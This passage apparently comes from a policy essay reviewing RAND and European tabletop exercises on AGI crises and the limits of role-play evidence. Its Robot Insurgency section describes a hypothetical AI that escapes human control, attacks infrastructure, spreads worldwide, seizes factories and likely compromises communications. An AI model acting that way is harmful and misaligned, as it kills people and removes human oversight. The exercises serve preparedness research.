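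*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran six times. The session begins with an intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to build AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

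The participants, who were playing officials, first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself and to have an agreed way of working with AI companies. Many then recommended steps that would have suited the companies very well, such as investing in them and relaxing energy rules so that data centers could get power. Some also suggested giving the companies sensitive or even classified data to train on.

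Participants disagreed mainly about which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China recommended speeding up American work or slowing down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that participants were more willing to consider options that could make a crisis with China less stable if they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting lead.

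Participants who saw a first-mover advantage also wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. This is some support for the idea that decision points give constrained leaders more freedom. Officials may set the checks aside without a dictator forcing them to, because they have become convinced that there is no time.

### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists the participants in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, which took place over two months from the spring of 2025.

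| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Two thirds of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and other research organizations, and only the last group consisted entirely of people who had worked in government. The officials had experience in the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and in intelligence, and some had been deputy secretaries.

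In the first half, somebody has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. All four groups spent time on who was responsible because the possible answers led to incompatible policies. If China was responsible, participants considered the attacks an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down computer networks.

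This is an unusually clear example of beliefs mattering more than character. The same cautious official could recommend preparing for war with China or cooperating with it, depending on who they guessed had written some software. Participants looked for steps that would make sense in every case, and suggested protecting important infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous machines.

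When participants did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned toward more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. A real president under the same pressure might do the same.

A week later in the story, investigators confirm that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Every group now wanted to fight back. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Every group also thought cooperation with China was essential and wished the two governments had set up a private channel beforehand. Participants in one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet links they needed to coordinate.

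The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on what to ask of people. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others feared that crowds would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

### Later exercises and what role-play leaves out

A later RAND report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants on a different crisis. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI makes an old biological threat somewhat worse or changes it completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. They agreed that better systems for detecting outbreaks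 early were the most urgent need.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at each session played members of a cabinet. The same discussion would carry more weight in some of those countries than in Washington, because a prime minister in a coalition government may need the cabinet's agreement, while an American president can act without it.

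Nobody plays the president in the American exercises. Participants only recommend a course of action, so the sessions can show how advisers argue but not what a leader does with their advice. Smith and colleagues asked for only light role-play, in which people represented their department's interests without imitating anyone who had held the job. They report the themes of the discussions rather than vote counts, and they adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Even with vote counts and a fixed scenario, four runs would be too few to compare bold groups with cautious ones.

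More fundamentally, the participants have nothing to lose, since no one is fired or killed if the plan fails. In a 2002 study, the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury asked people to choose between safer and riskier lotteries. People became much more cautious when the researchers multiplied real cash prizes by 20 or more, but their behavior hardly changed when the multiplied prizes were hypothetical.

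Their result suggests that role-players would be bolder than real leaders, but role-players could also be more cautious. Real leaders may have ambitions, grudges or a fear of prison that no analyst will reproduce in a two-hour exercise. People who have fought their way to the top of a government are also unusual, and the personalist rulers who matter most in the research on war are the least likely to take part in such exercises.

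Girven says the exercises aim for preparedness rather than prediction, and they are better suited to that aim. They are good for finding out which facts and beliefs change people's recommendations. RAND could test this properly by telling a random half of the groups that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead, and the other half that rivals would catch up within a year. The rehearsal of an intervention in China that CNAS recommends could use the same design. The rehearsal would still provide very weak evidence of how a particular president would behave with real missiles, but it might show how much of the decision that president's advisers had already made.
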